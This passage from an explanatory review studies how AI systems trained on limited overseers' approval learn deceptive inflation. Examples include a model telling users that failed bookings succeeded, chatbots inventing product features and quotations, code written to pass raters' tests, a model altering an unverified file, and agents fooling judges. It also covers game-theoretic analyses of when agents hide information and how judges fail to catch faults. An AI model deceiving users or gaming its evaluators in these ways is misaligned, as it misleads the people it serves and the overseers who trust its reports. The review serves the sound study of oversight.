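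The best mixture depended on the budget. Averaged over three datasets, the basic method gave these results:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels worked better on small budgets, which bought too few accurate labels to train on. There was no reason to buy cheap labels on large budgets, and a mixture was best in between. With a budget of $257, making 90% of the labels cheap splits the money roughly evenly between the two kinds.

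Adding two worked examples to each question raised accuracy by up to five percentage points for the same budget, probably because the examples drew out knowledge the model already had about the task. Larger models also needed fewer accurate labels. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten training examples. Mallen and Belrose consider this weak evidence about scale, since OpenAI's training service and the model's earlier training may also have helped. Still, it suggests that a few full inspections could be enough when the agent already has the relevant knowledge.

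Their cheap labels come from a small model that makes many kinds of mistakes, whereas raters who all watch the hand from the same camera make the same mistake. A model can learn to ignore scattered errors more easily than a consistent error that looks like a rule. Full inspections may also miss rare problems. At $257, the mixture includes about 135 accurate labels. If 1% of runs contain a hidden failure, 135 randomly chosen inspections have about a one in four chance of including none.

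Choosing which runs to inspect could help. Mallen and Belrose bought accurate labels for the examples on which the model was least certain, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a cost of $257. But a model trained on videos that always make a hover look like a grasp may be quite certain about the hover, in which case this method would not select it for labeling.

Full inspections could be more valuable when combined with a belief model. In the first robot example, it was still unclear how to divide the value of 4 between the grasp and the hover. Repeatedly comparing a fully visible hover with a miss would show that the hover is worth 0, and the video comparisons, which are easier to collect, would then give the right value for the grasp. Inspections would need to cover only the differences that the rater's ordinary feedback cannot settle.

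### Raters who believe different things

Correcting for a rater's beliefs is difficult in practice because developers rarely know what those beliefs were, and raters differ. Developers cannot infer the beliefs from feedback alone. For example, a rater who values an apparent grasp at 4 and a hover at 0 may think there is an 80% chance that the grasp is real and value a real grasp at 5, or think there is a 40% chance and value it at 10. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a person's values and way of choosing cannot both be learned without further assumptions.

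A wrong model of the person can badly distort what a system learns from them. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learning systems that had a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with systems that made the usual assumption of Boltzmann choices. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person could evaluate. A shopper may buy a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess a cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't account for this will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's inference moves strongly toward the opposite of the person's true preferences.

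These results also count against standard RLHF, which models raters as seeing everything and believing exactly what happened. That model is known to be false, so an approximate model of the rater's beliefs should often be better. But as the values of 3 and 8 showed, this isn't guaranteed when ambiguity remains.

How accurate a model of human behavior must be depends on the kind of error it contains. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The error they construct changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a certain condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The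 condition is roughly that once increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes that action more attractive again. Their experiments with simulated biases and real human data agreed with this more hopeful result. However, they studied people demonstrating a task, so their bound does not directly cover people comparing videos of an agent.

Differences between raters do the most harm when developers average over them. Suppose two raters both value a grasp at 5 and a hover at 0, but the first believes an apparent grasp is real with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. With β at 1, the first prefers the apparent grasp to a miss 99% of the time, and the second 62% of the time. If developers pool these answers and assume that both raters hold the average belief of 0.5, their system will value a grasp at about 2.8 instead of 5, even if it correctly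 values a hover at 0.

A system can learn from the two raters' disagreement if it keeps their answers separate and has accurate information about each rater's beliefs. The first rater values the video at 4.5 and the second at 0.5. Given their beliefs, these values form two equations whose only solution is 5 for a grasp and 0 for a hover. The same camera that left one rater's feedback ambiguous is then enough, as long as both raters want the same things. Developers could estimate each rater's beliefs by asking how likely the hand is to be holding the ball, and check the answers against runs that the developers later inspect in full. That is feasible for one question about a robot hand, but much harder for a coding agent whose raters may not know which questions matter.

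## Game theory on whether more information always helps the overseer

Full inspections and belief models both assume that an overseer does better with more information. One way to test this assumption is to ask what an ideal agent would show its overseer. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI agent receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what she values, so the agent has to learn it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies the version in which each side may see only part of the world. Because the two share their goals, an ideal agent gains nothing by giving the human a falsely good impression, and it would hide something only to benefit her.

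Such an agent can be more open than one trained by RLHF. Suppose it installs a graphics driver on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the driver works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an average payoff of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the agent turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best agent therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

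An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who didn't know the true state could produce B from A by discarding details or adding noise. Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the human plays optimally. They also find three situations in which even a well-meaning agent may have a reason to interfere.

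### Three reasons to hide something

An agent may interfere with what a human observes to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose a human lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent knows which versions work with her other software, but it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. If five are available and two work, she picks a working one from the full list 40% of the time. If the agent removes the other three, she always picks a working one, even if she doesn't know that the list is incomplete. The agent wouldn't need to remove anything if it could tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect such interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

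An agent may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, she chooses one of two computers, and later the agent chooses one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. Her choice can earn up to 1, and the agent's up to 10. Suppose both computers in her choice have ordinary processors, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to prefer either type. If the agent displays both accurately, she picks her favorite manufacturer and earns 1, but the agent doesn't learn which type she prefers and earns 5 on average by guessing. If it falsely displays one as the graphics type, her choice reveals her preferred type. She then gets her favorite manufacturer only half the time, but the average total rises from 6 to 10.5.

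Most users would call that deception. Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how often a display is false. The human could also reveal her preference without any false display, by picking the first computer if she prefers graphics chips and the second if she doesn't. But she and the agent would have to agree on this code, and it would override her ordinary preference between the two machines. If both sides can send messages, they don't need the false display or the code.

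The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, which makes it worth 4 on average. If the human follows the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, her average payoffs are:

Summary: 4σ(4) ≈ 3.93

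Manual: ½ × 7σ(7) + ½ × σ(1) ≈ 3.86

With the manual, she almost never gets the large choice wrong, but she gets the small one wrong 27% of the time. With the summary, she makes a mistake about 2% of the time. The agent therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

The calculation supports short summaries less than it seems to, because the human's errors in it depend only on how much is at stake, not on the manual's length or difficulty. The result also reverses for a more error-prone human, because she benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. At β = 0.5, the manual yields about 3.71 and the summary 3.52.

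Hiding information also has a downside when the human has knowledge of her own. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She saw the first number for every product. The agent saw the second number for some products and could hide products from her. If the agent had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. If it knew two of the second numbers and she chose almost at random, its best policy was to hide all but one product, which raised the average from 1 to about 1.21. A careful human would average about 1.33 from the full list, so the same policy would lower her payoff.

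### Why information still has no negative value

According to a standard result in decision theory, a person deciding alone can't do worse on average by receiving more information, because she can always ignore it. This holds in the CUDA example if we compare whole policies instead of single actions, even though the human does better with a shorter list. If she knows that the agent removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns from the short list which versions are compatible, something she couldn't learn from the full list. Neither list is more informative, because the short one omits the names of the other available versions and nobody could reconstruct either list from the other.

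Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal solution in which the agent's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with the human's observations. Suppose an optimal policy withholds information that another policy, with the same effects on the world, would reveal. If the agent switches to the second policy, the human can blur what she sees until it matches what she would have seen under the first, and then act as she did before. The payoff stays the same, so the more informative policy is also optimal. To avoid an endless series of ever more informative policies, the proof uses an optimal policy that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the world.

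The human in this proof must know the agent's policy and respond to it perfectly. The proof therefore doesn't cover the last two examples, where she follows her immediate preferences or makes mistakes. Someone who makes more mistakes on small choices can't just decide to act as if she had never read the manual.

### When an agent should ask before acting

Showing the human more information would matter less if the agent always asked her before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it goes ahead. If the human knows everything relevant and decides rationally, a robot that is unsure what she wants does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the robot each have information that the other lacks.

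In the paper's main example, an agent has code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over all four cases is 1. The agent does better if it runs older code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about newer code, which could crash her computer. The average payoff is then 7/4. If the agent could tell her which code it has, it could ask every time, and the average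 payoff would be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the human's information includes everything useful in the agent's, and that it never needs to defer if its information includes everything useful in hers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the best agent always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, it asks about only one of two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Taking information away from the agent can also make it defer less.

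Limited communication can have the same effect. In the example below, adapted from the paper, the agent knows which of three updates is ready, and the human knows which of four equally common machines she is using. Each number is the payoff from installing an update multiplied by how often that update comes up.

| Human's machine | Update X | Update Y | Update Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
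| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can't send messages, it does best to ask every time. The human doesn't know which update it has, so she approves only on machine 4, for an average payoff of 30/4 = 7.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, it does best to use them to distinguish X from Y and to install Z without asking, which earns 9.875. If it still asked every time, two updates would have to share a label, and it could earn at most 9.75. (The paper has 1 where this table has 1.5, and with the paper's value these two policies tie.) With three labels, the agent can again ask every time, and earns 10.375. X and Y can be arbitrarily rare if their stakes are correspondingly high. If they make up 2% of updates, then with two labels instead of none, the agent goes from always asking to asking 2% of the time.

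These agents defer less because doing so earns the human more. This is a problem only if the payoffs omit something she wants, and Garber and colleagues note that they may. An off switch is most valuable when the designers have given the agent the wrong goal, but the model excludes this case by assuming that the agent and the human share a goal. It also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty and that the agent acts only once. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

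### Paying a worker and judging an expert

Economists have long studied the case in which the two sides want different things. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, considers an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on what can be seen. Let a be the worker's effort, x the outcome and y some further signal. The signal is worthless for setting pay exactly when the joint probability of x and y has the form

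f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Here effort affects only the second factor, so once the employer knows the outcome, y provides no further information about effort. In every other case, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is, provided y costs nothing to obtain and use. Burglary insurance can illustrate the first case. Locking the doors may prevent a burglary without affecting how much a burglar would take. Once the insurer knows a burglary happened, the size of the loss provides no further information about whether the doors were locked, so an insurer that can bear the risk should charge a fixed deductible after any burglary and cover the rest.

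Holmström pointed out a surprising feature of this result in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The employer can work out in advance how hard the worker will try under a given contract, so the employer learns nothing new about effort from the outcome. Pay must still depend on the outcome, or the worker would have no reason to try. Similarly, an overseer who could predict an agent's behavior perfectly would still need to reward the agent according to what it did.

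The result also requires the employer to know how likely each signal is at each level of effort. A rater who misreads an empty log lacks that knowledge. The basic model treats effort as a single quantity, whereas real workers divide their time among tasks. Holmström came to think that firms should often avoid strong financial incentives, and cited Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

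More information can do harm when the person being judged wants to look competent. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who chooses between actions 0 and 1, one of which is right. Each action is right half the time, and half the experts are good. A bad expert's private evidence is a coin flip. A good expert's evidence always points to 1 when 1 is right, but is also a coin flip when 0 is right.

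If the employer sees only whether the choice succeeded, the expert does best to follow the evidence and is right 5/8 of the time. If the employer also sees the choice, picking 0 becomes risky, because an expert who picks 0 when 1 was right must be a bad one, while picking 1 when 0 was right doesn't count against the expert. Even an expert whose evidence points to 0 therefore picks 1, so the choice is right only half the time and the employer learns nothing about whether the expert is good.

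Prat shows that watching actions helps the employer pick out good experts as long as neither kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. Seeing results also discourages conformity, because an expert who ignores good evidence is more likely to fail visibly. Prat therefore expects organizations to keep decisions private until their results are known. He notes that in one study, pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategies, earned lower returns than mutual funds, though the two differ in many other ways.

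Holmström's employer gains from any informative signal because the contract fixes in advance how the signal will affect pay. Prat's employer can't make such a promise and will judge the expert by the action after seeing it. AI developers have an advantage over Prat's employer because they can record everything an agent does but reward only its results. The same choice arises with an agent's written reasoning. But this works only if developers can see the results. In the failed driver installation, the user couldn't, and rewarding the agent for steps that look competent could teach it to imitate what a competent agent would be expected to do.

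### Shared goals and known policies

No training method guarantees that an agent shares its overseer's goals, so an agent that shortens a list may be helping its user or may be engaged in deceptive inflation. The assistance game explains why shortening a list can help the user, but not how often it does. It also describes only optimal policies, which are extremely hard to compute in general, and training may produce quite different ones. Emmons and colleagues did not test their models on people. They suggest studying other accounts of human error and games with several humans and agents.

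They also suggest that AI systems could tell users when they have withheld information and let users override that choice. In the CUDA example, the user could then restore the three missing versions and check whether they really are incompatible with her software.

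## Training experiments with raters who see or check too little

The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification describes which policies are rewarded in training, but not whether a real training run will produce them. Researchers can test this by training a model on a limited overseer's approval, measuring its true performance separately, and checking whether approval rises while performance falls.

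Some of these experiments withheld a crucial fact from the overseer, and these come closest to the theorem's assumptions. In others, raters had the evidence but too little time to check it. The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used small models.

### Facts the overseer never saw

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues trained a small network to move around a 25-square grid, wanting it to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The overseer could tell the two apart only on marked squares, and the network's input included the marks. Ending on a ghost on a marked square earned −1, while ending on a diamond or on a ghost on an unmarked square earned +1. The network learned to avoid ghosts on marked squares and go to nearby ghosts on unmarked ones.

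This result is unsurprising, because the reward counted every unseen outcome as a success. In one control, discarding the episodes with unseen outcomes didn't work, however long training continued. In another, a network trained on a similarly small share of episodes, but with labels for both marked and unmarked squares, eventually learned the task. This suggests that the problem was partly that labels were missing in the situations the network could recognize as unwatched, and not only that there were few labels.

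A language model learned something similar from a hidden error message. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained. Another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive training examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

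In one of their four settings, a user asks the model to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool returns an error that only the model sees. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book, or to talk users out of their plans.

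This is very close to the failed driver installation with discarded errors. It is deceptive inflation in practice, because the ratings rise when users believe in bookings that don't exist. However, the tool failed every time, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If most bookings succeeded, the incentive would remain, as in the installation example, but it would arise less often during training.

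Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the full conversations, including the tool's errors, and remove those it judged harmful from the training data. They told it that the user could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The model being trained stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Although the filter had all the evidence, it often failed to recognize this steering as harmful.

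The other three settings depend less on hidden facts. In one, users describe an addiction or a violent impulse to a chatbot that acts as a therapist, and some reward the chatbot for encouraging the behavior. These users can read everything the chatbot tells them, so the result concerns manipulation more than partial observation. It also shows that an average can easily hide a problem. When only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest, and its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. In another run, a preference for red or blue was the only clue to which users were vulnerable, and the model learned to use it.

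In the checklist experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file that its evaluator did not verify. Williams and colleagues point out that the experiment used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks, leading from flattery toward reward tampering, and that the more serious behavior was very rare. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can extend a habit of pleasing its evaluator to changing the evaluator's records, but weak evidence that ordinary training would have this result.

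### Letting raters see the consequences

If raters approve of false claims because they haven't seen the consequences, they could judge later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to show raters consequences without the wait, called *hindsight simulation*. A model simulates what happens after the user acts on the agent's advice, and the rater sees this simulation before giving feedback.

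Their main test was set in a shop where a chatbot can see a table of products and features, while the customer has to ask about them. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without 8K scores −1. Buying a suitable set scores the lowest price of any suitable set divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable set was available for $800 scores 0.8.

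Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shopping chatbots, using feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training, but Llama-2-7B's true score fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

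They then had 200 people try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they learned the outcome, so a company relying on end-of-conversation ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The participants chose from a few fixed questions and received prewritten replies, but they were real people, and the facts hidden from them were the same kind hidden from the simulated customer in training.

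Hindsight simulation has an advantage over asking raters to predict the outcome. The simulator doesn't read the chatbot's advice, so the advice can't make its forecast too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulator makes mistakes. But an agent can still exploit a mistake it didn't cause. If the simulator assumes that every television lasts ten years, for example, training may favor recommending cheap sets that break after two. Christiano's condition for sound oversight, that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors, would then fail because of the simulator's errors rather than the rater's.

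The shop is also an easy case because a table records which products have which features. Someone simulating the consequences of a coding agent's work would have to know about the bug the agent left behind. Participants in the human study also learned whether a product was suitable only if they bought it. A rater with only that information could not penalize a chatbot for talking a customer out of a good purchase. The booking model learned to do something similar when a filter stopped it from lying.

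*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the false claims directly, again with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It found that training for immediate user satisfaction raised the rate of positive claims from 21% to 85% when the truth was unknown, and from 12% to 68% when the claim was false. These figures are more precise than satisfaction ratings, but they come from the same generation of small models.

### Answers that people had the means to check

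Raters often have the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with human raters on two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

Thirty-five people judged the answers, and they had three minutes and the full passage for each one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues compared the verdicts on answers with those that other people had reached without time limits, and the verdicts on programs with the results of a full set of about 34 tests per program.

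They trained the first model in two ways, once with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots and once with a specific one based on people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
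|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, with invented quotations and statistics that people found persuasive. Their programs became harder to read and better at passing the raters' tests. In one example, a wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed a rater's first test.

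Rater carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full test sets. Those models became more accurate, and people approved their wrong outputs far less often than the wrong outputs of models trained on flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors so convincing.

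### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* has since cast serious doubt on the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens (short pieces of text) of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

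The critics then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. Carroll had also worked on the booking experiment, and the critics do not deny that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they dispute that the original question-answering experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so.

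Chandna and colleagues' explanation is less certain than their correction. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot be the only cause of the earlier decline. They also counted a run as exploiting the reward only if accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues required only that the reward improve much more than correctness, and a model stuck near chance could still meet that definition.

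A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That may be a reasonable experiment, but their paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

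The experiment is relevant to partial observation because its reward model never saw the passage, making it a good example of an overseer without the evidence. Training against this reward model produced arguments that fooled people who had the evidence. But the agent usually lacked the evidence too, so it was bluffing rather than concealing something it knew. This makes the experiment a poor test of the informed oversight problem.

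The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training or the human study, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

### Newer agents trained on the verdicts of model judges

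By 2026, similar measurements covered agents that operate computers and phones, with judges in place of human raters. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3VL-8B to carry out tasks in three computer applications. A judge's verdict determined the reward. A separate rule-based check, not used in training, recorded whether the agent had completed the task. Over 75 training steps with a judge called CUAJudge, the share of runs the judge approved rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the share that passed the check rose by only 5.1. With the paper's own judge, those shares rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points.

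Both agents did improve, which might be surprising given the 2024 experiments. But five sixths of the apparent improvement under CUAJudge was not real by the rule-based measure, so the overseer's overestimate grew during training. It is unclear from these figures whether the judge lacked the relevant evidence or misread it.

A small difference in a judge's accuracy can noticeably affect the agent trained on its judgments. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter phone agent reached a 55% success rate on easy tasks when trained with rule-based checks that were 95% accurate, and 45% when trained with GPT-5-mini as the judge, which was 92% accurate. GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model were both 89% accurate, but about 6% of GPT-5.2's approvals were wrong, compared with about 20% of Qwen's. The agents trained with them reached 43% and 40%, respectively. This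 fits the idea that wrongly approving bad work does more damage than wrongly rejecting good work, but the paper calls the comparison only suggestive because the GPT-5.2 and Qwen agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It measured whether the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. The paper reports that having the model play both sides of a debate reduced this decline. This practical result doesn't depend on the strict conditions of the theorems about debate.

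### Larger models and real users

Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, though Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion. All were far less capable than the best models of late 2026. A more capable model might find gaps in oversight that a small one would miss, but it can also do more of its work properly. The failed replication suggests that this matters, because once the model could read the passage, it had much more to gain from learning to answer correctly. Greater ability would not have helped in the booking experiment, because the tool always failed and honest reports of the failure earned bad ratings. Larger models should therefore reduce the problem most on tasks where they can succeed honestly, and least when the work fails for reasons they can't control.

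Simulated raters weaken some results more than others. The therapy experiment depends on how often real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, and an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor way to estimate that. The booking experiment requires only a rater who prefers a confirmed booking to a failed one and cannot see the error, and almost any customer fits that description. Still, none of the 2024 experiments trained a model on live ratings from people. The people in Wen and colleagues' study judged the models only after training, although earlier human judgments had shaped two of the three rewards.

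Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training a coding model on its interactions with the company's users. Cursor considers reward hacking a bigger risk in this kind of training than in simulations, but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get something done and will object when it doesn't work. Each attempt then serves as a bug report. This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice before they respond, but a traveler with a false booking confirmation may give the chatbot a thumbs-up and not discover the problem until much later, at the airport.

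## Experiments that change how much of a run a judge can see

In the training experiments, the agent's behavior and the judge's mistakes changed together, so it was often unclear whether a judge lacked evidence or misread it. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the agent's work fixed and varying how much of it the judge sees. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk.

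### One fault at a time

The desk handles refund requests. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the item's refund policy and checks whether the customer is eligible. It then refunds the authorized amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. The script never makes a mistake, so Mohammadi could create faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the rest. Each faulty run has a *clean parent*, the correct run it came from.

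Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged: the agent skips the eligibility check, refunds the wrong amount, looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, or requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist. The other two change the reply. The agent either stops early and says it will get back to the customer, or adds an invented promise. The test set had 50 runs with each kind of fault and 100 clean runs.

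The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. In one setup, it read only the request and the final reply. In another, it read every step and had instructions to check each one against the desk's written procedure.

### Flagging faulty runs without detecting the fault

Researchers often measure a judge by its *recall*, the share of faulty runs it flags. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76%, depending on the kind of fault. The judge cannot have detected any of these faults, because they changed nothing it read, so these figures are not evidence of partial success.

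Mohammadi therefore also measured *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

If a fault doesn't change what the judge reads, the judge is equally likely to flag the faulty run and its parent, so Δ is zero on average, however capable the judge is. In the experiment, the judge gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 such pairs.

The recall figures came from the judge's general tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that can only occur when a refund is due therefore had the highest recall. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same faults fell to 20–26%, while Δ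 stayed at zero.

Sorting the faults by their consequences is also misleading, because it makes the reply-only judge look good at catching serious faults. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not. Subtracting its flags on the clean parent runs reduces these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points, and both come entirely from faults that changed the reply.

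An agent trained on this judge's verdicts would therefore not learn to check eligibility, just as the robot hand could not learn to grasp instead of hover from raters' judgments of video clips.

### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

When the same model read every step and checked each one, it flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Since this judge had both more evidence and different instructions, Mohammadi ran a further test that varied them separately. The table shows Δ on those 200 faults:

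| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Telling a judge to check steps it can't see has no effect. (The −0.01 comes from one pair, where the software gave different answers to the same prompt.) Showing it the steps helps a lot, even if its instructions concern only the reply. A judge that saw the steps but had reply-only instructions flagged all 100 refunds that were for an unauthorized amount or made without an eligibility check. It flagged 32 of the 50 requests for a nonexistent product's policy, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

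The step-checking judge did much worse on invented promises, flagging only 9 of 50. It caught a promised €10 voucher all eight times, but caught the other three invented sentences once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had canceled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and called the run clean with 92% confidence, although its instructions listed unsupported claims as a fault and it had the evidence to recognize this one. By a keyword count, the judge mentioned the invented content and accepted it in at least 11 of its 41 explanations for missed promises.

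Taking a majority vote over three answers tripled the cost but did not measurably improve the results, because the judge usually missed the same promises each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, the highest of any judge, but its Δ was about zero.

### How many alarms would be real

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty, which makes any judge's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The reply-only judge flags 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If only 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, with the same mix of faults, it would raise about 31 correct alarms and 314 false ones. Only 9% of its alarms would be correct, compared with the 5% of randomly picked runs that would be faulty.

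The step-checking judge flags 86% of faulty runs, or about 43 of the 50. All of its alarms would be real if it never flagged a clean run, but a test with 100 clean runs can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would raise about 34 false alarms, and about 55% of its alarms would be real.

### When the evidence is missing

Often a judge's view contains some evidence of a fault, but not all of it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any judge that sees a single record:

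balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV

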